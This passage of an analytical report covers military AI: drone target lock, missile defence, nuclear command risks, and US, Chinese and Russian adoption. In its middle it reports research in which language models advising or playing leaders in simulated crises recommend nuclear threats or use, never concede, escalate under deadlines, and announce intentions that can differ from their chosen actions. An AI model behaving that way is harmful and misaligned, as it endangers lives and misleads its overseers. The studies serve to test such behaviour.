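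Ukrainian drones can steer themselves to a target with a function called target lock. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the pilot finds and marks the target on the screen, and the software then tracks it and steers towards it even if the link and GPS both fail. The function is also useful without jamming, because the Hornet drone communicates through Starlink satellites and a steep dive can break that connection. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, likewise reported in June that people still flew the drones by hand until the final approach.

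The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs nearly seven drones for each hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it. The estimate comes with the caveat that Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point on the target.

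A more recent test is less informative than it sounds. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, ran what they called the first large trial of such guidance under a single scenario. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target from over 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of seven companies passed. If a drone's true hit rate is p, its chance of passing is:

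3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits half the time would pass the trial half the time, and one that hits 75% of the time would pass 84% of the time. The published scenario also mentions neither jamming nor camouflage, so the trial doesn't settle how well the software copes with camouflage. CSIS says it sees through camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye, while the drone maker Ihor Matviyuk, quoted earlier, says camouflage hides more than half of targets from it.

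It is also unclear how common AI guidance has become. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that drones with an autonomous final approach made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that the military wanted to raise this to at least half within the year. The ministry now says that AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of 2026 (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). Without a starting figure, that could mean anything from hundreds of strikes to hundreds of thousands.

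Many units avoid jamming by steering their drones through a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses now trail one, up from about a fifth. The cable has no radio signal to jam, and it lets the pilot steer all the way to the target. Jamming still gives armies a reason to use on-board guidance, but the availability of cables weakens the argument that they have to hand the final approach to software.

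### What remains a human choice

Target lock is action after approval, as defined earlier, except that the pilot can't call off the attack once the link has failed. This matters little over short distances. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from 500 metres arrives 18 seconds later, which is too soon for most targets to have become something the pilot wouldn't have approved.

In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert describes greater delegation, in which an operator can guide a drone to an area and the drone then searches for and identifies a target by itself. That drone would be an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because the software selects what to attack. The same expert warns that a drone sent 200 km alone could develop an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. At 100 km/h that flight takes two hours, and in that time civilians could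 arrive where the intended target had been.

Sources disagree about how often AI selects targets in combat. UNN reports that AI recognises and selects targets in practically every video of long-range Ukrainian strikes on Russian supplies, while Zhluktenko says people keep a meaningful role in every system now in use, especially in choosing the target. The videos can't show who is right, because a strike would look the same whether a person or a program had marked the target. Ukraine says that some drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, used AI to reach their targets after losing contact with their operators. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the drones chose those targets.

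When her report came out, Bondar told the journalist Scott Nover, for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. The technology has advanced since then, but the ministry still says that a person decides whether to use force. Terminal guidance is well established, but the evidence that Ukrainian drones regularly select their own targets is weak.

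### Missile defence, swarms and uncrewed aircraft

Missile defence leaves more decisions to machines because there is so little time. A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 30. The crew has less time than that to decide, because its own interceptor needs time to fly out.

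People therefore make the main decision beforehand. They define which speeds, heights and directions count as a threat, and in automatic mode the system fires at whatever fits unless someone stops it. A person formally supervises the system, but nobody can review much in 30 seconds. This arrangement works best at sea, where almost nothing except a missile flies straight at a ship at such high speed. The sky over a land war is full of friendly aircraft, so rules written in advance are much more dangerous there, as the Patriot incidents of 2003 showed.

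A slower threat gives people more time to decide. Ukraine uses interceptor drones against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* describes how an operator locks on to a Shahed and the interceptor then homes in by itself, despite bad weather, jamming or operator mistakes. This automates the steering but not the choice of target. It also puts civilians at less risk than a strike on the ground because the target is an uncrewed aircraft, although wreckage can still fall on someone.

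A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide the work among themselves. Footage of a mass attack doesn't prove that a swarm was used, because each drone may have had its own pilot. The Ukrainian company Swarmer says its software has coordinated small groups of drones in combat, but that is a supplier's claim. In a swarm, one person may approve an attack without knowing which drone will hit which target, and jamming can cut the links between drones as well as the link to the operator. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even if AI had brilliant ideas for making swarms work, people would still have to build the factories and make thousands of small decisions before an armed force could use them.

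Uncrewed combat aircraft have advanced further in tests than in war. In 2023 AI software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots aboard. Such tests show that software can fly well when fractions of a second matter, but not that any air force has let it decide whom to shoot down. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also concern that decision.

### Four jobs in nuclear command

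A nuclear force needs people or machines to detect an attack, carry messages, prepare options and decide whether to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that outsiders do not know how any country uses AI for these jobs. It calls handing the launch decision to AI absurd and points out that nobody has seriously proposed it. The other jobs are more realistic candidates for AI, and each can fail differently.

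| Job | What AI might do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Combine data from satellites and radars | A false alarm, or a missed attack |
| Communications | Route messages and detect intrusions | A real order gets lost, or a forged one gets through |
| Planning | Choose flight paths and propose responses | The leader sees a narrow or misleading set of options |
| Launch authority | Order the use of weapons | An irreversible mistake that nobody had a chance to refuse |

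In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live American early-warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. A good training tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce, so an AI system that judged only those data would almost certainly have classified them as a real attack. A person could check other evidence, such as whether there was a political crisis that might explain an attack.

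More accurate software would not necessarily solve this. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Ten out of eleven alarms would be false. For 99% of alarms to be real, the system could raise only about one false alarm in 270,000 years. Nobody could run a test long enough to confirm that rate, so a leader would have to rely on the system without knowing whether it was reliable enough.

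The danger also depends on which weapons a state relies on. Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which gives a state a reason to launch them on warning, before the incoming warheads land. A state that relies on submarines can wait to see whether the attack is real. The same false alarm is therefore much less dangerous in a state that relies on submarines than in one that relies on silos, even if both use identical software.

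Fearon thinks communications are easier to protect. States can keep more of these systems off outside networks and combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. These steps would make it much harder for an AI system to forge an order, but an attack could still temporarily cut the connection.

AI can also raise nuclear risk even when it has no role in nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of an AI system authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war. If the satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. A rule that covered only nuclear systems would not prevent this.

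### What the nuclear powers have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both stressed the importance of "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording, which comes from China's account of their meeting, does not mention early warning, communications, planning or the choice of targets. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it set out no way to check compliance.

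The United States and France had each made pledges with broader wording before the meeting. The United States says it will keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and France has endorsed nearly the same language for its own decisions. Britain promises human political control of its weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which openly allows for AI elsewhere in the system.

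The list has since grown. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have committed in some form to human control over nuclear use: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The count leaves out Israel and North Korea. These seven states have not all promised the same thing.

In one possible command system, software would read the sensors, conclude that an attack is under way and recommend a response, and the only person involved would be the leader who approves it. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording and probably the British pledge. It would be harder to reconcile with the American and French wording, because the software would have taken every action that informed the decision. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes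 the assessment of warning data. Given the automation bias described earlier, a leader with ten minutes and no other source of information would probably accept the recommendation. The present promises largely leave open the more plausible uses of AI, though they do rule out the least likely one.

### Language models in simulated crises

Planners may use language models to prepare options, so researchers have tested what the models recommend. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran the largest of these studies in 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening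 or using nuclear weapons.

The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE 4.5 and 23% from GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Models chose one of these two options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference was larger than the effect of adding sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike, which raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

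Inconsistent answers are probably a bigger problem for a military user. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On about a quarter of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once could not know that a second attempt might have recommended something very different. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

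The study is limited by its multiple-choice questions, which left out options such as private talks or a request for more information, and by its lack of human answers for comparison. All the prompts were in English, which may also have affected the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested prompts in Japanese, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models then recommended a strike far less often.

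Models behave very differently when they play the leaders themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They chose from 30 options, described in words, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale where nuclear signalling starts at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and threats of strategic strikes at 850, with all-out war at 1,000.

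| Share of a model's games that reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That may be too high, because the category includes everything from 450 up, so a player who jumped straight to a strategic threat at 850 would count without having fired anything. The figures for all-out war include simulated accidents, in which Payne's game replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. These accidents produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

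The models' failure to back down is harder to discount. Eight options involved some concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. After a nuclear action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, a defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

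One study found nuclear use in under 2% of answers and the other in nearly every game, but part of the difference is repetition. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models played to win against an opponent who was also escalating, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again. Neither study shows what a model would do inside a real headquarters, but together they suggest that a model's caution in a single answer is weak evidence of how it would behave over a long crisis.

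Earlier studies of much weaker models had similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which five models each played eight countries over a simulated 14 days. All were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The details of these older results don't reliably hold for newer models. In an older benchmark, models were most aggressive when they played the United States, whereas Jensen and colleagues found the fewest nuclear recommendations, on average, for that country.

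### Could AI-aided research expose submarines?

AI could also affect nuclear forces by speeding up the research that other weapons depend on. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter a first strike because an attacker can't find them all. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines and use them for decades. In this scenario, before the last one was first deployed, sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level once expected at the end of its service life.

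This is a hypothetical, not a forecast, and a tenfold increase is a very demanding assumption. If AI makes a share s of the research k times faster and the rest continues at its old pace, the overall speed-up is:

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose half the work is analysis and the other half is building sensors and testing them at sea. Even if AI did the analysis a thousand times faster, the field would move only about twice as fast. For the field to move ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work, including most of the sea trials.

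Physics also limits how far away better sensors can detect a submarine. A submarine's metal hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and magnetic detectors can pick up the disturbance. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, though they say nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. But the disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a detector has to be about 1,000 times as sensitive to work from ten times as far away. AI could still help by separating a faint signal from ocean noise or by combining many weak signals, and with a large network of cheap sensors, each one would need less range.

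Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about how much AI will speed up research. They quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AI could even slow science down by improving the predictions of wrong theories enough that researchers keep using those theories. An AI company also has an interest in presenting its product as historically important. The example is still useful because a navy chooses a submarine design decades before it retires the last boat, so even a twofold speed-up, rather than a tenfold one, would be reason to worry.

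### Fearon's case that mutual vulnerability would survive

Fearon thinks even AI far beyond human ability would be unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. His main reason is that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. To escape this threat, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's weapons or an almost perfect defence.

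A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. If each of n launchers has an independent chance p of being destroyed, the chance that none survives is:

p^n

With 100 launchers and a 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% the chance rises to 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of losing at least one city. The attacker would also have to trust its estimate of the chance of destroying each launcher, although it could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. Fearon sees this as a limit on what AI can do, because greater intelligence can't supply the missing test data.

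The defender can also add decoys, hide weapons in new places or choose its moves at random. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy navies. A state could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling a nuclear bomb into an enemy's country or sending it into a port on an uncrewed underwater vehicle. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia for Operation Spiderweb, though nuclear devices would presumably be harder to hide.

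Fearon makes a persuasive case about where the competition would end up, but his remedies take time. A navy can't move its submarines to a lake in a week, and new decoys have to be designed, built and tested. He accepts that AI could weaken present forces, that the race to restore them could be dangerous, and that fear of a first strike could make an intense crisis worse. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A state might therefore panic over a breakthrough that didn't work.

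The two arguments are compatible if the danger lies mainly in the transition. A state that suddenly lost confidence in its submarines would have to rely more on missiles it could launch on warning. Its leader would then have only minutes to judge an alarm. That would make it more tempting to use AI in early warning, where nobody can test it properly.

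## How do the major powers differ in deploying AI?

The US military has more money, computing power and commercial AI models to draw on than any other. China has the world's largest manufacturing industry and strong AI models that anyone can download, but its own analysts doubt that its forces are ready to use AI well. Russia is short of chips and developers and has learned most from fighting in Ukraine. The evidence on the three countries is uneven. For the United States it consists largely of published orders and budget requests, for China of tender notices and journal articles, and for Russia mostly of wreckage that Ukraine has examined.

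### Doctrine

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven projects. Three concern fighting: Swarm Forge tests ways to fight with and against AI, Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and the Agent Network, described earlier, builds agents for planning and strikes. Two concern intelligence, one of which is meant to turn findings about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". The other two are the GenAI.mil portal and a programme of agents for office work. Each project had six months to show users a first result.

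Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", so the department should use a system that doesn't always do what its users intend rather than wait a long time for a better one. The memo doesn't distinguish between travel forms, where he is probably right, and nominating targets, where the simple test given earlier favours waiting whenever checkers catch too few errors.

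China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation as three overlapping steps. Mechanisation gave it tanks and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected them through networks. "Intelligentisation" adds AI to help recognise threats, choose a response and coordinate the units that carry it out. For example, a network delivers a radar picture to the commander within seconds, and AI adds a proposed response, with a missile battery already assigned to each target.

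The Belfer Center says China officially adopted this goal in 2020. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection, Qi Haotian connects the goal to the PLA's target of basically completing its modernisation by 2035. He thinks neither China nor the US is willing to appear weak in military AI, and warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

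Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Russia's defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022, but most of what outsiders can confirm about its use of AI concerns individual drones.

### Money

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own section in its budget request for fiscal 2026, at $13.4 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that $9.4 billion of this was for aerial vehicles and only $210 million for ground systems. The total is a poor measure of AI spending because it includes remotely operated systems, which may make no decisions themselves. The money is also widely scattered, as *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows.

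The request for fiscal 2027 is far larger. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) seeks $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Of this, $46.0 billion is for AI infrastructure and $6.8 billion for putting AI tools into weapons, other systems and office work. Maven and a related network for coordinating strikes would get $2.3 billion.

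A separate $53.6 billion is for a programme called Drone Dominance. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that less than a third of it, $16.9 billion, would buy uncrewed systems. Defences against enemy drones would take $14.4 billion, logistics $13.5 billion, and the software and testing that let drones work together $4.5 billion. The office that would receive most of the drone money had $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Its budget would grow about 240-fold in a year, an increase few organisations could spend well.

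Both the $46.0 billion and the $53.6 billion depended on Congress passing a later bill, so they are evidence of what the Pentagon wanted rather than what it has bought.

Comparable figures for China and Russia don't exist. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated from nearly 350 contracts that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The estimate is old, leaves out secret contracts and uses a different definition of AI. Definitions greatly affect the totals. The Belfer Center cites a forecast that global military AI spending would reach $38.8 billion in 2028, but the US request for 2027 alone is one and a half times that amount, mainly because it includes data centres.

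### Access to models and compute

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection to deploy AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). SpaceX now owns xAI, which makes Grok. Some of these companies mainly supply models and others mainly supply chips or cloud services, so the agreements cover most of what the military needs to run AI on classified data.

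The German broadcaster DW reports that the Pentagon's AI agreements allow "lawful operational use" and leave out Anthropic because of its dispute with the department. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese account of the agreements, notes that the Pentagon uses several suppliers to avoid depending on one. In a July letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), critics in Congress complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in the contracts.

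Hegseth's memo requires suppliers to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. This keeps the military from working with outdated models, but leaves testers little time to find problems such as GPT-5.2's aggression when it faces a deadline.

The Pentagon also wants its own computing power. It would spend $46.0 billion to replace scattered clusters of chips with a central site for training, regional centres next to the major commands, and containers of chips that units can take into the field. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes plans for hardened data centres cleared for highly sensitive intelligence, and puts the fiscal 2027 figure at $29.5 billion. The figures may differ because the larger sum covers several years. At an assumed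 $50,000 per advanced chip, including its share of the building, power supply and network, $46.0 billion would pay for about 920,000 chips.

China has less computing power than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity in the AI supercomputers it knew of and China about 15%. Most of that capacity is civilian. US export controls have restricted China's access to the best chips since 2022, though the US government has changed the limits several times and smugglers have evaded them. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, so the shortage affects how many copies the PLA can run more than whether it can use AI.

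Russia has the least capacity of the three and no developer that competes with the leading American and Chinese ones, but it can download open-weight models as easily as anyone else.

### What Chinese records and analysts show

The PLA buys AI from a wide range of suppliers. In a 2025 CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024, state-owned defence companies and their institutes still led, but universities and newer private companies won many of the contracts. This is the aim of China's military-civil fusion policy, which integrates civilian technology companies with the armed forces.

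Chinese military researchers adopted open-weight models early. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to gather intelligence and answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce this on people who already had the files. Chinese models have since become good enough to replace Llama. Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the Belfer Center describes researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used DeepSeek's model to generate military simulations.

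A tender shows that a unit wanted a product, but not that the product arrived and worked, or that anyone relied on it in an exercise. The PLA also keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices, so these may overstate the share of office software.

Chinese experts often express less confidence in military AI than official doctrine does. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and finds concern about poor military data, inadequate sensors and networks, and a lack of good testing. Data are a particular problem because China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Many of the experts also doubted that commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they can't inspect. Qi likewise warns that opaque algorithms and unreliable data could mislead people, and that a very fast battlefield might "seduce"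 commanders into escalation. Some of these experts may exaggerate the problems to win funding, but American officials have made similar complaints about their own data.

The PLA's command culture could slow its adoption of AI or speed it up. A commander and a political commissar share authority in most PLA units, and officers have reason to refer decisions upward, so an AI agent that acts alone fits badly. But the PLA has complained for years, under the slogan of the "five incapables", that some of its commanders can't assess a situation or make operational decisions. Leaders who distrust their officers' judgment may welcome software that advises them or lets headquarters supervise them more closely.

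### Russia's documented systems

Russia's announcements are a poor guide to what its forces can do. Russia promoted the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, as ready for combat and sent it to Syria. In 2018 Russian military researchers disclosed that operators there had repeatedly lost contact with it, twice for up to an hour and a half. The vehicle depended on remote control, so it was useless during those periods.

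In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia chip, and could navigate by comparing its camera picture with stored images of the ground. Ukrainian officers also reported finding an Nvidia computer and a thermal camera in a new version of the Shahed drone.

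Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to foreign parts in Russian weapons, but such parts are hard to fake when others can inspect the wreckage. The hardware shows that Russia can put image recognition on a cheap drone despite sanctions, but not whether a person had already chosen the target on a given flight. The evidence that Russia regularly lets drones select targets is therefore about as weak as the evidence that Ukraine does.

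### Who may approve use

In the United States, a commander approves a strike, but Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also requires senior officials to review and approve certain systems before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Hegseth's memo creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Because the directive is department policy rather than statute, the board could apparently waive these reviews too, though it is unclear whether Hegseth intended that.

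The memo also aims to remove suppliers from the decision by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. China gets a similar result from laws that compel companies to cooperate with state security organs. An American company can still refuse to sign, though it would lose the contract.

China officially supports human control over military AI, but the Belfer Center found in 2025 that China had not yet formalised principles like those of the United States, Britain and India. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, makes the largest decisions. Russia has told UN negotiators that its armed forces adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022 and that people remain responsible for how the weapons are used. Neither government publishes enough for outsiders to tell which rank may let a system act alone.

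### Israel, Ukraine, Britain and NATO

Israel's intelligence units write much of their own targeting software but have used American cloud services to run and store it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that military intelligence had used them to store Palestinians' phone calls. A state that rents its computing power can lose it during a war, which helps explain why the Pentagon wants to own data centres.

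Ukraine relies on front-line units to choose their equipment. Units earn points for confirmed hits and can spend those points on drones in an online market, so good products spread quickly. Ukraine has also used foreign software. The Belfer Center credits Palantir's tools with helping it combine commercial satellite images and secret intelligence before long-range strikes around Kherson.

Britain plans to spend £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" that will connect its sensors and weapons by 2027. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. But the alliance can only supply shared software. Each member decides how its own forces may use it, and a joint operation may have to follow the strictest member's rules.

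### Do the powers compete in spending or adoption?

Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI spending, which was below 1% of the defence budget in the United States, was too small to count as an arms race. In his view, the powers compete more over how well their forces use AI. Much of the technology comes from commercial companies and spreads easily, so having it gives little lasting advantage.

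His figure is now out of date. The fiscal 2027 request would devote 4% of the US defence budget to AI and its networks, or about 1% if Congress rejected the data centres and the rest of the mandatory money. His argument about adoption doesn't depend on that figure, however. It is easiest to see by adding two delays:

total lag = months behind the best models + months to put a model into use

Suppose one force has access to the best models but takes 18 months to put each into use, while its rival gets models six months later but deploys them in six months. The rival would then be using technology that is 12 months old rather than 18. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the rival's models could complete cyber tasks about 2.4 times as long as the first force's models could. AI may improve more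 slowly at other military tasks, which would make the gap smaller.

American experience supports Scharre. In 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field vast numbers of cheap drones. According to a commentary in Defense One, the program was weakened by stalled progress, unstable funding and the lack of a permanent home, and the Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says the Pentagon has historically deployed too little AI. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil platform nearly eight months after Hegseth asked for new models within 30 days.

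Hegseth's memo reads like an attempt to win the contest Scharre describes. Components that refuse to share data must justify the refusal within seven days, and exercises that don't use AI meaningfully may lose funding. Future funding for AI systems will depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help the mission. Usage is much easier to measure than benefit to the mission, so units may use AI just to raise their usage figures.

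Spending still matters when hardware is the bottleneck. A force with enough chips for 10,000 agents can't run 100,000, however well organised it is.

### What each might deploy

Suppose all three powers had professional-level AI for most military jobs. What follows is inference from their present strengths and shortages, not a report of their plans. The number of agents a force can use with human review is the smaller of two quantities:

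usable agents = min(agents its compute can run, reviewers × agents each can review)

The country with the most compute may have the most to gain from removing human reviewers. As a hypothetical example, if the United States and China each had 20,000 qualified reviewers who could each oversee ten agents, each country could review 200,000 agents. If the United States had compute for a million agents, it would have to leave 800,000 idle or let them work without review. If China had compute for 100,000, it could review them all with half its reviewers, so it would gain more from better chips or smaller models than from removing reviewers.

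The United States would probably favour using many AI agents for analysis and staff work. It has the data centres, suppliers with access to classified networks, and a large, expensive workforce that already uses Maven and GenAI.mil. The budget request for Drone Dominance is nearly eight times the $6.8 billion for integrating AI tools, but spending is a poor measure of how many agents a force will use, because each drone must be bought while software is cheap to copy. A stronger reason for doubt is that staff agents threaten officers' posts, as Horowitz's theory predicts. The Pentagon could therefore end up using a million agents to write drafts while replacing few staff.

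China would probably favour cyber agents first. They need little compute, don't depend on combat data, which the PLA lacks, and don't require its commanders to give up authority over troops. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy test network, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group is an early example, if the attribution is right.

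China could also build cheap autonomous weapons in enormous numbers, since its companies make most of the world's small commercial drones. But the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, too wide for the short-range drones that dominate the front in Ukraine to cross. The Communist Party may also hesitate to buy weapons that nobody can recall once the enemy jams their links. The tenders that mention DeepSeek are some evidence that the PLA also wants AI agents for staff work.

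Russia would probably favour cheap autonomous weapons. It faces jamming daily, has years of combat video for training, and can run image recognition on a small imported chip without a data centre. But fibre-optic cables solve much of the jamming problem without AI, and Russian forces used them widely before Ukraine did. Russia's chip supply also depends on smugglers and China. Its intelligence services, which cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, might benefit more from cyber agents running on downloaded models.

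The forecast for Russia is the most reliable, because its forces already use the hardware. The forecast for China is the least reliable, because so little is public about what the PLA does with the systems it buys. All three forecasts assume that today's shortages persist. AI that could design chips, write training data or manage a drone factory would ease some of those shortages, and in a war each side would quickly learn which of its rival's methods to copy.

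## What do the rules now in force forbid?

No treaty in force bans a weapon because it contains AI or selects its own targets. The law of armed conflict forbids certain attacks, regardless of the weapon used. Most of the other rules are national policies that a government can change on its own, or promises with no penalty for breaking them. The biggest dispute of 2026 was over limits that a company, Anthropic, applied only to its own models.

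### The law of armed conflict

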